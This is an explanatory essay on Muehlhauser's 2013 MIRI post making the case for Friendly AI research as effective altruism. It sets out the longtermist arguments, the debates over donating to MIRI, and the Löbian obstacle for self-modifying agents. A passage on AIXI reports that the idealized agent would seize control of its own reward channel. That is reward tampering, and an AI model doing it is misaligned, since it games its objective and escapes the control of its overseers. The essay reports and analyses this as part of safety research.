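# Luke Muehlhauser's 2013 Case for Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism

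## What did Muehlhauser's 2013 post argue?

Luke Muehlhauser's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* is a short post on whether research into making advanced AI safe is an especially efficient way to do good. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small research non-profit in Berkeley, California, published it on its blog on 5 June 2013, when Muehlhauser was its executive director. He offered the post as a sketch to start a discussion, and some of the most useful material is in the footnotes.

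MIRI was founded in 2000 and was called the Singularity Institute until early 2013. According to a profile it wrote for a book on effective altruism (MIRI 2014), its founding premise was that creating "Friendly AI", meaning smarter-than-human AI with a positive impact, might be a particularly efficient way to do good. MIRI used the term "Friendly AI research" for technical work on how to design a self-improving AI that keeps humane goals, an early form of what researchers now call AI alignment.

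Effective altruism is a movement to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with money and time. The movement was small in 2013. MIRI's *Greetings from the Executive Director* (2013) reports that a little over 60 people attended a summit in Oakland that summer. The movement's best-known figures and groups were the philosopher Peter Singer, the charity evaluator GiveWell and the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford. Muehlhauser describes effective altruism as decision theory applied to philanthropy, meaning that a donor should pick the act with the highest expected value. To find an act's expected value, the donor multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. For example, a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives. He concedes that nobody can do this calculation in full for a real choice, and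 that most of the movement's research concerns what to do instead.

### From the far future to Friendly AI

The argument starts from *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, a philosophy dissertation that Nick Beckstead had finished at Rutgers University the month before (Beckstead, 2013). Beckstead argues that, from a global perspective, what matters most in expectation is the general path along which our descendants develop over millions, billions and trillions of years. He distinguishes three kinds of benefit. Curing a child's blindness has a proximate benefit to the child. It may also speed up development slightly, since the child grows up to be more productive. Some acts also produce a trajectory change, a lasting difference in how well the long-run future goes. Preventing human extinction would be an extreme trajectory change. The framing of the US Constitution is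 one of his milder examples, because a different group of framers could easily have written a different document, and it has been hard to change since.

Here Beckstead disagrees with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that altruists should concentrate on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Beckstead answers that a small but lasting improvement in values or institutions might be much easier to achieve than preventing a catastrophe. Muehlhauser follows Beckstead, and says only that reducing existential risk could be the best kind of trajectory change. The question is still disputed. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from January 2026, argues that altruists should look beyond existential risk unless likely futures are either extremely good or close to worthless.

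Muehlhauser then brings in AI by asking the reader to suppose that Beckstead is right and that machine superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in practically every field, is "probably inevitable". For the second supposition he refers to a book Bostrom had not yet published, and he names one likely exception, a global catastrophe that halts science first. If both suppositions hold, he says, almost any difference we make to the far future must come through our effect on how superintelligence develops. A superintelligence could override whatever else is happening in the world, and would do so according to the values its makers had put into it, deliberately or not.

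Muehlhauser compares the situation to sending a probe to colonize distant solar systems before the expansion of the universe carries them out of reach forever. In this analogy, what happens on Earth will affect those systems only if it affects what goes into the probe.

Muehlhauser gives the argument in five steps in a footnote. Beckstead suggested this version in private correspondence, but Muehlhauser says that Beckstead did not necessarily endorse it.

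1. To a first approximation, the future of humanity is all that matters.
2. That future depends far more on how machine intelligence unfolds than on anything else.
3. So there is a very strong presumption in favor of any project that makes machine intelligence unfold in a better way.
4. Friendly AI research is the most promising route to that.
5. So there is a very strong presumption in favor of doing Friendly AI research.

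Muehlhauser thought step 4 was the most dubious of these steps and the least explored in the literature. This was candid of him, since he ran MIRI and step 4 is the only premise about the kind of work MIRI did. The earlier steps are also open to doubt.

### Is the future all that matters?

Beckstead supports step 1 with a calculation. He puts the probability that humanity survives for a billion years at 1% or more, and the probability that, if it does, it lasts 100 trillion years at 1% or more as well. This gives an expected future of at least 0.01 × 0.01 × 100 trillion years, or 10 billion years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is then worth 10,000 expected years of civilization, or 100 centuries. A worldwide triumph that made the present century go twice as well would be worth one extra century, so the cut in risk is worth 100 times as much, leaving indirect effects aside.

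This requires that good future periods add value, that they add the same amount regardless of when they occur or what happens in other periods, and that a gamble is worth exactly its expected value (Beckstead calls this risk neutrality).

Many people object to placing so much value on future people. On a strict person-affecting view, bringing a happy person into existence is not good in itself, since nobody would have missed out otherwise. Anyone who holds this view can leave the hundred centuries out of the calculation and so reject step 1. Beckstead's main reply is that the view very implausibly implies that extinction would hardly matter except through its effect on people now alive. A milder version gives future people less weight. He objects to it by comparing two public health programs, one protecting toddlers alive today from a disease and the other protecting a larger number of toddlers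 a few years from now. It is hard to believe that the first is better just because the other toddlers do not exist yet. Giving future people slightly less weight also isn't enough to defend the ordinary view of what matters. Even if they count for a tenth as much, the one-in-a-million cut in risk is still ten times better than doubling the goodness of the century.

In MIRI's *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (2013), an interview from the July after the post, Muehlhauser describes how he argues people out of the person-affecting view. He usually begins with the physicists' picture of a "block universe", in which no moment is privileged as the present, and future people exist just as we do. Beckstead accepts the physics but thinks it counts only against views that privilege people who exist at present, and only weakly even against those, because "people alive now" is clear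 enough for practical purposes.

Someone could also care about future people and still think that total value has an upper limit, so that the billionth good century adds almost nothing. Beckstead's counterexample is a government that has decided to build an asteroid defense. It then learns that a vast and happy civilization, now out of reach, seeded life on Earth long ago, and it concludes that the defense matters less because so much value has already existed. That conclusion does seem absurd, but it is less clear that it is worse than the odd result of letting trillions of future years outweigh everything else. Beckstead writes that he is not very confident in his thesis. Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), later claimed to reach a similar conclusion from a much broader set of moral and empirical views than his.

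Someone who rejects the value the post places on future people may well still have a reason to support Friendly AI research, because if superintelligence arrives within a few decades and goes badly, it will harm people already born. But the research would then have to compete with malaria nets on lives saved per dollar, and the post contains nothing that would help with that comparison.

Risk neutrality is the other weak point. Nearly all of Beckstead's 10 billion expected years come from a possibility he gives odds of one in 10,000. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, published in the philosophy journal *The Monist* in 2024, accepts the longtermist's values and disputes only the risk-neutral rule for choosing. His opening case is a birdwatcher who can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or another where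 she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. It seems quite reasonable for her to choose the first, even though the expected number at the second is 50.

He models this with a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which a cautious person gives extra weight to worse outcomes. To find the weight on an outcome, he raises the probability p of doing at least that well to the power k, then subtracts the corresponding number for doing strictly better. With k = 1 this is ordinary expected value. Setting k = 1.5 is cautious but hardly eccentric, since it makes an even chance of 100 birds worth about 35 birds for sure.

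Pettigrew then imagines a donation that lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 and spreads the freed probability over the other possible futures in proportion to their probabilities. A long happy future has a probability of one in 100,000, and a long miserable one, as bad as the other is good, has a probability of one in 10 million. By expected value, the donation is worth around a billion years of very happy human life. But at k = 1.5, the weight on the happy future drops to about one in 32 million, while the weight on the miserable future rises to about one in 7 million. The miserable future then counts for more despite being a hundred times less likely, so the donation does harm on balance, and hastening extinction would rank best. Pettigrew leaves open what to conclude, and expects many readers to blame the longtermist's values.

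He also argues that the result applies even to people who are not cautious themselves. He suggests that the leader of a roped climbing party should turn back if some of the party would rather not risk the summit, and that we are in much the same position with future generations. In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) reply that a duty not to expose others to serious danger without their consent would explain this intuition more naturally, without averaging attitudes to risk. They claim only that Pettigrew's example gives his principle little support, not that such a duty exists. They also point out that our choices partly determine who will exist later and how cautious those people will be, so there is no fixed set of attitudes to consult.

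Their other reply bears more directly on Muehlhauser. If great caution is right and avoiding a long miserable future comes first, it is better to work on the things that could make the future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism, than to give up on having a future. However cautious people are, they should prefer that any probability taken away from miserable futures go to good or middling ones rather than to extinction. This seems right, and it suits Friendly AI research fairly well, because that research aims to change what a superintelligence values as well as whether people survive it. A reader who gives up risk neutrality can therefore still prioritize the long-run future, but can no longer assume that more future is always better.

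Beckstead also raised a difficulty for his own thesis. The simplest principles that support it also imply that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, beats any chance of a finite one. He calls this fanaticism and says he has no solution. MIRI's 2015 post *AI and Effective Altruism* rejects appeals to tiny chances of vast payoffs and bases the case for the institute on a high probability of disaster if nobody acts. It also quotes MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2013 that one more dollar adds only slightly to the probability of success in any large undertaking, and that there is nothing fanatical about that as long as the undertaking as a whole has a serious chance. This argument is a better basis than step 1 alone, but it depends on a claim about how likely disaster is, and Muehlhauser did not defend one in June 2013.

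### Does everything pass through superintelligence?

Muehlhauser himself raised a problem for step 2. Too little iodine early in life impairs brain development, so solving India's iodine deficiency problem might produce thousands of additional world-class thinkers two generations later, who might help humanity get through a dangerous century more intelligently. He said he did not think this likely, but he used the example to show that ordinary aid can have what he and Beckstead call ripple effects, and that these could outweigh direct attempts to change the trajectory.

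Beckstead's dissertation includes a calculation that shows how much speeding up development by a single year could matter. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a war between nuclear powers in the next hundred years, a 1% chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1% chance that a major nuclear war ends in extinction. Suppose also that getting through the same stage of development in 99 years instead of 100 lowers the chance of war from 1% to 0.99%. The risk of extinction then falls by one in 100 million, which on his earlier figures is worth 100 expected years of civilization. He admits that somebody else could produce a calculation with the opposite sign, but he finds it hard to believe that the effects cancel out.

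The iodine example is compatible with the picture of the probe, since some of the children the program helps may grow up to build the probe or govern the country that builds it. But the example weakens the impression that only work on the probe affects its contents. If nearly all long-run influence goes through superintelligence, then so does the influence of iodized salt, and the question is how large that influence is compared with that of a year of mathematics in Berkeley. When Muehlhauser asked in the July interview how anyone might find out, Beckstead suggested surveying a wide range of causes, as GiveWell had begun to do, and studying how past civilizations coped with unprecedented challenges. Both suggestions were for research that might find an answer, which nobody had at the time.

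Some influence might also bypass superintelligence. A war or pandemic that ended civilization first, the kind of catastrophe Muehlhauser mentions as an exception, would settle the far future without AI, so work on preventing it would count as well. Vinding points out in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that AI could also come to dominate gradually, over many decades or even centuries. In that case there might be no single launch, and laws and customs would have a long time to shape the result. Beckstead mentions in a forum comment that he had recommended, in a talk, thinking of AI as a matter of long-term technological and cultural lock-in. That category is broader than sudden catastrophe and leaves more room for this slower influence.

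Doubts about step 2 can also weaken the case for step 1. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that many longtermists regard AI as the leading existential risk of this century, so weak arguments for that danger would also weaken the practical case for prioritizing the far future and make work on poverty and global health relatively more attractive.

### From an important problem to useful work

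Step 3 looks like the least controversial of the five. Muehlhauser says that it follows informally from steps 1 and 2, and read literally it is close to a truism. If the future is all that matters and AI determines it, then a project that actually makes machine intelligence unfold in a better way is an excellent use of people's time. But nobody choosing between projects knows in advance which ones will have that effect, or how large it will be.

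Suppose that one problem matters a thousand times as much as another. If an extra year of work would remove one ten-thousandth of the smaller problem but only a billionth of the larger one, the year would do a hundred times more good if spent on the smaller problem. Economists would call the good that one more worker or dollar does, given what others are already doing, its marginal value. Work on an enormous problem can have a marginal value near zero because no one knows how to make progress, or because the useful work has to wait for something else.

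Beckstead had made this objection against Bostrom nine days before Muehlhauser's post. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, writes that showing one problem to be bigger than another only weakly supports working on it. One also needs to know how much effort is already going into each, how tractable they are, and what more resources would achieve. Muehlhauser had commented on a draft of that piece and cites it in his own. Yet the five steps contain no premise about any of these factors until step 4, where the phrase "most promising" has to cover all of them. Vinding makes the same objection about AI in particular, arguing that even if AI will dominate the future, it does not follow that either technical safety research or AI governance is the most promising thing to work on.

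So "very strong presumption" overstates what steps 1 and 2 support. They give a good reason to look closely at projects that might affect how AI develops, and to accept more uncertainty about them than one would in choosing a malaria charity, but they don't settle whether to do any particular project.

### What Muehlhauser left open

Muehlhauser ended with three "potential defeaters", or ways the argument could fail. One or more of Beckstead's moral assumptions might be wrong, our effects on the far future might not pass almost entirely through superintelligence, or Friendly AI research might not currently be a particularly efficient way to influence how superintelligence develops. For the last of these, he listed alternatives without ranking them, including research on AI risk strategy, better technological forecasting, improving science in general, improving and spreading effective altruism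 and rationality, and "many others". He expected that he and others in the movement would examine the defeaters in later posts.

Muehlhauser does not give career advice or ask for donations. He also does not estimate cost-effectiveness or assign a probability to any of the steps. He remarks that evaluating malaria nets or cash transfers is already hard, and that evaluating attempts to shape the far future is harder still.

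Muehlhauser also does not claim that MIRI should build a superintelligence. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about this, and when they revised MIRI's bylaws in early 2013 they compromised. The institute would do research, raise awareness, give advice and, only "as necessary", implement such a system itself. Muehlhauser hoped that this would never be necessary, and noted that few people thought a non-profit had much chance of building one first. He worried that the world's elites might not find the problem fashionable until AI was only a few decades away, when it would be especially difficult to develop the mathematics before it was needed.

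## Did the argument justify giving to MIRI or working on Friendly AI?

Muehlhauser did not appeal for support in the June post, but he did in April 2014, in a profile of MIRI on the institute's blog. There he also gives some reasons, missing from the five-step argument, to think that more work on the problem would help. He calls Friendly AI research "tractable, urgent, and uncrowded", and ends by inviting readers to fund it or get involved in other ways. Some effective altruists did give. In October 2014 a Tumblr user, whom Slate Star Codex's *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014) quotes, complained that nearly every effective altruist they knew donated to MIRI, but acknowledged that their acquaintances might not be typical.

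Muehlhauser called the work tractable because MIRI's researchers and visitors were making conceptual progress on definite open problems, such as how an AI could keep its original goals while rewriting its own code. He considered it urgent because MIRI and surveyed AI scientists expected smarter-than-human AI in the second half of the century, if not sooner, and mathematics of this kind often takes several decades, since each result builds on earlier ones. He also considered the field uncrowded, with perhaps fewer than five people in the world doing Friendly AI research full time.

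That small number is the most persuasive part of the case, because the first people to work on a neglected problem can often find the easiest results. In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, a summer 2013 thread on MIRI's discussion site LessWrong, Yudkowsky compared the problem to a rope that hardly anyone was pulling. A commenter, roystgnr, replied that the lack of other researchers was excellent evidence that nobody would make MIRI's work redundant, but also weak evidence that MIRI had overestimated the problem. Carl Shulman, a research fellow at MIRI, pointed out that Bill Gates and Peter Norvig of Google knew about the risk and thought it was too early to act. A field can have few researchers because people have overlooked it or because there isn't much useful work to do yet, and counting them doesn't show which.

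### What the work required

In the 2013 MIRI post *AGI Impact Experts and Friendly AI Experts*, Muehlhauser described the people the institute was looking for. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. AGI impact experts would do strategic research, which meant forecasting AI, working out its effects on society and identifying which interventions would help. Friendly AI experts would do the mathematics.

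Muehlhauser set a demanding standard for expertise. Following the psychologist Anders Ericsson, he counted people as experts only if they reliably did better than others at the typical tasks of their field, as strong chess players do at choosing moves. Recognition by colleagues was not enough, since respected stock pickers sometimes do no better than novices.

A Friendly AI expert has to produce new results in mathematics, which other people can check fairly easily, turn philosophical ideas into formal ones, as Claude Shannon did with information, and read a mathematical description of an AI and see how it would behave. Muehlhauser illustrates the last skill with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's specification of an idealized intelligent agent. Yudkowsky read the equations and saw that the agent would try to seize control of the channel that delivers its reward, and that it might drop an anvil on its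 own head because the mathematics treats the agent as separate from its surroundings. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring independently demonstrated both problems in technical papers. Muehlhauser sent readers who wanted to learn these skills to a list of courses and textbooks on MIRI's website.

It is harder to see how anyone could meet the standard for an AGI impact expert. Muehlhauser writes that nobody had found a reliable method of long-term technological forecasting, and that experts and laypeople were particularly bad at predicting AI. Forecasters improve when they quickly find out whether they were right, which they can't do with a forecast about 2060. He recommends stating probabilities as numbers, comparing them with other people's, and breaking a long forecast into parts that can be checked sooner. The advice is sensible, but someone who chose this career in 2013 could not have found out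 whether they were good at its main task. By Muehlhauser's own definition, there may have been no AGI impact experts. This matters for more than careers, because the claim that Friendly AI research is the most promising way to influence superintelligence is the kind of judgment such an expert would make.

Muehlhauser also describes MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge as "funding-limited", and "to some degree" also "person-limited", because so few people were developing either kind of expertise. In later terms, they were mainly funding-constrained and partly talent-constrained, which slightly favors donating over retraining.

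### What the recruiting produced

MIRI held five research workshops in 2013, one of three weeks and four of one week. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, 35 different researchers took part. Fifteen had a PhD, three held a faculty position, and nearly all were under 30. From June to December MIRI received 227 applications for future workshops, not counting spam and people who clearly could not do mathematical research. By the time of the review, it had processed 180 and judged 60 promising. Of those 60, 23 attended a workshop that year, and about half of those 23 had had little or no previous contact with MIRI. Muehlhauser expected to hire two participants in the first half of 2014, one of them subject to a visa.

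At the end of 2013 MIRI had five full-time staff and only one of them, Yudkowsky, was a researcher, so the two new hires would triple the number of researchers. The list of courses also had some effect. About a dozen people wrote to MIRI about it, and at least one, Nate Soares, learned enough from the textbooks to attend a workshop he could not have attended before.

These figures are decent evidence that MIRI could find able people outside its circle, and so had a use for more money, but they are not evidence that the workshops made a good outcome from AI more likely. To judge that, a donor would need to know what the recruits would have done otherwise, and whether the problems they worked on were relevant to the AI that people would eventually build.

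Muehlhauser also reports that the workshops introduced many researchers to Friendly AI, but fewer of them went on to do independent work on it than he had hoped. If a field grows only when one institute hires, donors have to pay for every new researcher.

Overall, he judged that MIRI had made about as much public research progress in 2013 as in the previous 13 years combined. He called this a subjective impression, and MIRI had published little technical work before 2013. He added that, counting unpublished work, Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress in those earlier years. That may be true, but donors could not check it because they could not read the unpublished work.

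### The case against unproven causes

Some effective altruists who accepted Beckstead's view of the future still thought donors should give elsewhere. Wildeford (2013), in *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes (and you should be too)*, agrees that the far future matters most by far and that people can influence it, but denies that anyone knows how to do so reliably. Wildeford, who then wrote as Peter Hurford, had decided to resume giving to GiveWell's top charities.

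Wildeford's best evidence comes from global health, where people can check the numbers. A published estimate had put the cost of a year of healthy life from deworming at $3.41. GiveWell checked the spreadsheets, found five errors and arrived at $326.43, almost 100 times as much. Estimates for speculative causes are much looser, and nobody can audit them in the same way. Wildeford also cites research by James Shanteau, who found that experts perform badly when they get no feedback and have to deal with changing situations and human behavior. This agrees with what Muehlhauser had said about forecasting AI.

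Wildeford then asks whether the reader would pay $2 for a chance to win $100, knowing only that the odds are somewhere between one in 150 and one in 10. He finds the bet uninviting, but it looks rather good. The simple average of the two odds makes the ticket worth about $5.33, and even the geometric average, which is closer to the lower figure, makes it worth about $2.58. A buyer who trusted the range and could afford to lose $2 should probably take the bet. With speculative causes, however, the range itself may be badly wrong. Wildeford's example is mortgage-backed securities before the financial crisis, where an estimate of risk could change by a factor of 160,000 depending on whether defaults were assumed to be independent or perfectly correlated.

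Errors this large are a good reason to discount any estimate that looks spectacular, but not to treat everything unmeasured as worthless. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum made this point with the smallpox vaccine, which was a highly unproven cause because it was the first vaccine. The example is a little unfair because people remember the risky efforts that succeeded, a bias Wildeford himself lists.

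A more serious difficulty is that he admits he doesn't know the long-term effects of giving to GiveWell's charities either. If the far future matters most, there is as little evidence for the most important effects of a malaria net as for those of a theorem. He can still prefer the net if he thinks guesses about the far future should count for so little that the net's known benefit decides the choice, as he seems to.

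Wildeford makes one exception, for projects that help donors learn which causes have a high impact. He would fund these as long as the learning is real. Muehlhauser's defense of MIRI that summer nearly fit this exception.

### How much difference could one organization make?

The LessWrong thread began with a question about how MIRI could know that its probability of success was "medium", as Yudkowsky had argued. He answered that nobody else appeared to be doing similar work, and that if this were an ordinary mathematical problem, people would expect funding and workshops to lead to progress. A commenter called Furcas accepted that there would be progress but doubted that it would lead to success, because there would be only one chance to get a superintelligence right and other researchers were racing to solve the easier problem of building one at all.

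Shulman thought both sides needed to separate the cause from the organization. He gave all work on AI risk, combined over time, a "small-to-medium" probability of making an astronomical difference. MIRI's part had to be far smaller, he argued, because it was tiny compared with governments and the rest of AI research, its approach might turn out to be irrelevant, AI might be too far off for its early work to matter, and others might do the same work later. He still believed that MIRI had reduced existential risk, though by less than 10 percentage points, and he wanted estimates because donors and workers had other options.

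Some of the disagreement came from two ways of crediting MIRI for a success. In another LessWrong comment, *PASCAL’S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*, Yudkowsky goes through an estimate from a recorded talk in support of the institute. The speaker multiplied an 80% chance that AI eventually arrives, an 80% chance that it kills us without safeguards, a 40% chance that people manage to build safeguards and a 30% chance that current work is the reason they do, which gives about 7.7%. Yudkowsky thought the 30% was arguably too low, since even if MIRI collapsed and somebody else succeeded, MIRI would probably have had something to do with it. Another commenter objected that the 30% has to be the chance that we live with MIRI and die without it. This is the right test for a donor, because an organization can play a part in a success that would have happened anyway.

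Yudkowsky did not want to rest the case on tiny chances, and said he would disown the talk if it gave Friendly AI no more than a one-in-2,000 chance of saving the world. But he declined to estimate MIRI's own chance, saying he did not know how. He thought the skeptics' rules would have ruled out Apple and Google in advance, along with his own plan to write the most popular Harry Potter fan fiction on the internet and use it to recruit mathematics olympiad medalists. Shulman replied that Yudkowsky had also been confident before projects that failed.

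Shulman said he would accept that he had been badly wrong if independent AI experts, blinded as far as possible to whose work they were judging, found MIRI's workshops many times more productive than similarly qualified researchers. Yudkowsky thought academics were terrible judges of anything that lacked overwhelming evidence. The two did not agree on a test, so donors in 2013 had to rely mostly on their own opinions of Yudkowsky's judgment.

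Still, a small chance of making the difference can justify a donation. Shulman pointed out that most laboratories working on a malaria vaccine will never invent one. Governments and philanthropists had spent over $100 million on asteroids, though the chance of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs is roughly one in 100 million a year. By that standard, cutting existential risk by 10% would be worth trillions of dollars, and a charity with a much smaller chance of making the difference could deserve funding.

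### Other uses of the same money

Shulman had just spent a month among effective altruists in England, and he listed what donors there were considering. They could support groups that were building the movement, such as 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to altruists. They could give to GiveWell's charities to help GiveWell grow while it and others looked for the best ways to affect the far future, or pay for more researchers to join that search. They could also put the money in a donor-advised fund, an account that gives an immediate tax deduction and keeps the money invested until a better opportunity appears.

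These options conflict with Muehlhauser's claim that Friendly AI research was urgent. To illustrate the conflict, Shulman asked whether an altruist in 1960 should have preferred ten smart people trying to build Friendly AI from 1960 to 1980, or a billion dollars, a large movement, better forecasting and several research teams, all starting in 1990. The second option seems clearly better. Yudkowsky answered that he would rather have both, and that this was why MIRI had diverted some resources to the Center for Applied Rationality, a group that teaches reasoning skills, until it was established.

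Although Muehlhauser headed a research institute, he guessed in his reply that movement-building and learning were "still the best things to do right now" about AI risk. He still argued that MIRI deserved money, because most of the explicit learning about existential risk was happening at or near MIRI and FHI. He preferred funding this learning to saving in a donor-advised fund, since large funders tend to step in once there is good evidence that a project works.

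Paul Christiano, a MIRI research associate, had worried that such work lacked suitable people more than it lacked money. Muehlhauser disagreed, arguing that with more money MIRI could run more workshops and hire able and willing researchers, and FHI could buy more of its researchers' time. He also knew plenty of effective altruists who could gather data on questions such as how fast different parts of AI were progressing, but he had no money to pay them. Shulman largely accepted these examples but added that somebody still had to show they were better than the alternatives, or than waiting for other people to enter the field and do the work better.

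Muehlhauser defended even MIRI's mathematics partly as a way to attract talented people and to find out how hard the problem was. These benefits do not appear in the five-step argument. They make a more modest and probably better case for giving to MIRI, because a donor could fund a few years of work and then see what people had learned from it. But they do not show that Friendly AI research was the most efficient way to do good.

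### A worked comparison

An example with invented numbers shows what a donor would have had to estimate. Suppose all work on AI risk has a combined 10% chance of deciding whether the future goes well. MIRI does 1% of that work, its approach has a 20% chance of being relevant, and there is a 50% chance that nobody else would later do the same work. The chance that MIRI's work decides whether the future goes well is then 0.10 × 0.01 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

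Now suppose a movement-building project costs the same and makes the whole field 0.5% more effective, raising its chance from 10% to 10.05%. That project's share is 0.05%, five times MIRI's.

The value of a good future is the same for both projects, so it cancels out of the comparison. The movement-building project is five times better whether the future holds a billion lives or a trillion trillion, so the vast stakes Beckstead describes cannot help anyone choose between them. The choice depends on the other estimates, which are fragile. If MIRI's approach were certain to be relevant, the two projects would be equally good. Yudkowsky accepted this kind of calculation for comparing two efforts to reduce existential risk.

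The value of the future does not cancel out when MIRI is compared with malaria nets, but on these numbers MIRI would do better even if future people counted for nothing. If a disaster would kill the seven billion people alive in 2013, a 0.01% share in preventing it is worth 700,000 lives. At Wildeford's figure of $2,500 a life, saving that many with nets would cost $1.75 billion. If MIRI's true share were a thousand times smaller, nets could save as many lives for $1.75 million. A small institute might spend that in a year or two, so the comparison would be close. GiveWell found an error of almost 100 times in an estimate about deworming pills, so a donor could not rule out an error of 1,000 times here.

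The calculation also assumes that any effect of MIRI's work would be good. Wei Dai, another commenter in the thread, thought that research on problems such as decision theory could bring AGI closer and might even help somebody build a dangerous one. He preferred strategic research, publicity about the dangers, and work on questions such as consciousness and ethics that would be less useful to AGI developers. Yudkowsky did not believe that MIRI's work could be harmful on balance, and said that researchers should mostly keep results that speed up AI to themselves. Wei Dai replied that every AGI researcher was equally unconvinced that their own work was harmful. If there were a one-in-four chance that MIRI's work would do as much harm as it would otherwise do good, its expected value would fall by half.

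The case for working on the problem was stronger than the case for donating, at least for a few people. If there were really fewer than five full-time researchers in the world, one more would have enlarged the field by more than a fifth, which few donors could have matched. Most people could not have done the work, since MIRI judged only a third of the applications it had processed promising. But an able mathematician could read the textbooks, apply to a one-week workshop and find out within months whether they were good at it.

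## Was mathematics the right kind of research?

Of the steps in his argument, Muehlhauser was least confident in the claim that Friendly AI research is the most promising way to make machine intelligence turn out well. By June 2013 this research mostly meant mathematics, a focus chosen only a few months earlier. In a strategy post that April, MIRI (2013) announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and shift its research to mathematical problems in Friendly AI.

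MIRI doubted that more outreach would achieve much, and thought FHI and the Cambridge centre could do it better because of their universities' prestige. It still valued strategic research, and Shulman was to spend nearly all of 2013 on it. But good work of this kind was hard to buy, because few people knew enough to contribute, and newcomers struggled to catch up when most of the analysis wasn't written down clearly. MIRI thought it had a comparative advantage in Friendly AI theory, since Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop it.

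MIRI also expected academics to engage more readily with mathematics than with strategic research on AI, which depends on assumptions that many researchers reject. A mathematician can quickly understand a precisely stated problem and enjoy working on it without caring about AI risk. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it on its blog. For similar reasons, MIRI put mathematics ahead of Friendly AI philosophy, which included problems that nobody could yet state precisely, such as how to extrapolate human values. MIRI hoped these would eventually become mathematical problems.

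These are good reasons to expect that funding mathematics would produce mathematics, but weaker reasons to expect that the results would make AI safer, because a theorem can interest Gowers without having any bearing on a future AI.

Muehlhauser gave further reasons that October, in a conversation that MIRI (2014) published as a transcript. He thought technical work attracted more capable people than strategic research did, and he wanted those people to think about strategy as well. He was therefore starting a reading group on a draft of Bostrom's book and bringing in workshop participants. Elsewhere he gave the example of Christiano, who came to the subject through a puzzle about using cryptography to confine an AI and became a good strategist after more than 200 hours of talking to Shulman. Muehlhauser also expected to learn some strategically important facts only by trying to design a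 Friendly AI, such as whether researchers could make an existing AI design safe or would have to start from scratch.

Yudkowsky argued more simply that civilization did not seem to be handling the problem, so MIRI should gather people who could solve it. He had little hope that an AGI project 30 years later could use MIRI's results to fix a dangerous design. He thought the results would help only a project that had worked with great care from the beginning. His case for the mathematics therefore required somebody to eventually build an AI on it, whereas on Muehlhauser's account the work could be worthwhile because of the people it attracted, even if nobody ever used the theorems.

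### The Löbian obstacle

The problem MIRI publicized most in 2013 concerns an AI that rewrites its own code. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky explains why he thought such an AI would need something like mathematical proof. If each rewrite carries an independent risk of disaster, the risks add up. With a one-in-1,000 chance of failure each time, an AI has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rewrites safely, and less than a 1% chance of getting through 5,000. Testing can make the risk per rewrite small, but a valid proof from true axioms adds no such risk.

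So suppose that an AI takes an action only when it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to replace itself with a smarter successor that follows the same rule. It cannot check the successor's actions one by one, because it cannot predict what something smarter will do. It has to argue in general terms:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
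2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So everything the successor does will be safe.

The AI can establish the first line by reading the successor's code, but T cannot prove the second. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if a system such as T proves "if T proves P, then P", it also proves P. If T could prove the second line for every action, it could therefore prove that every action is safe, including launching the world's nuclear missiles. A consistent system that can prove only true things about safety cannot prove the second line, so the AI cannot approve a successor that reasons just as it does.

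Löb's proof uses a self-referential sentence S that is equivalent to "if T proves S, then P". Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P". The following argument can then be carried out within T. If T proves S, it also proves that it proves S, and from these two it proves P. But if T proves P, then P is true. So if T proves S, then P, which is equivalent to S. T has now proved S, so it can also prove that it proves S, and P follows.

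*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the result to sentences of this kind and three ordinary assumptions. Roughly, T can prove that the consequences of what it proves are also provable, it can prove that it has proved something, and it can prove that it has this second ability. The paper argues that most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on logics that become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves in this way, and it proposes two logics that avoid the problem.

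An AI could get around the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker system that its own system, T, can prove sound. But the successor would have to do the same for its own successor, so the AI would be able to prove less after each rewrite.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff released a draft paper on this problem the same week as Muehlhauser's post. They used the term "tiling" agents for agents that approve close copies of themselves with similar goals, because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They found technical ways around the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two constructions in which each of an endless series of agents can justify activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. It also discusses the more modest solution of letting the second agent prove theorems but not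 act. For an AI that rewrites itself, this might mean putting some of its code off limits.

The draft extended the approach to deterministic environments that the agent only partly knows, and very crudely to environments involving chance. It did not give a satisfactory rule for an agent that reasons with probabilities or has limited computing power, and any real AI would fit both descriptions. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the paper was very far from how a realistic AI would work, but compared it to describing a machine that plays perfect chess with infinite computing power. He argued that this description is far from Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov, but that someone who cannot give it is confused about chess.

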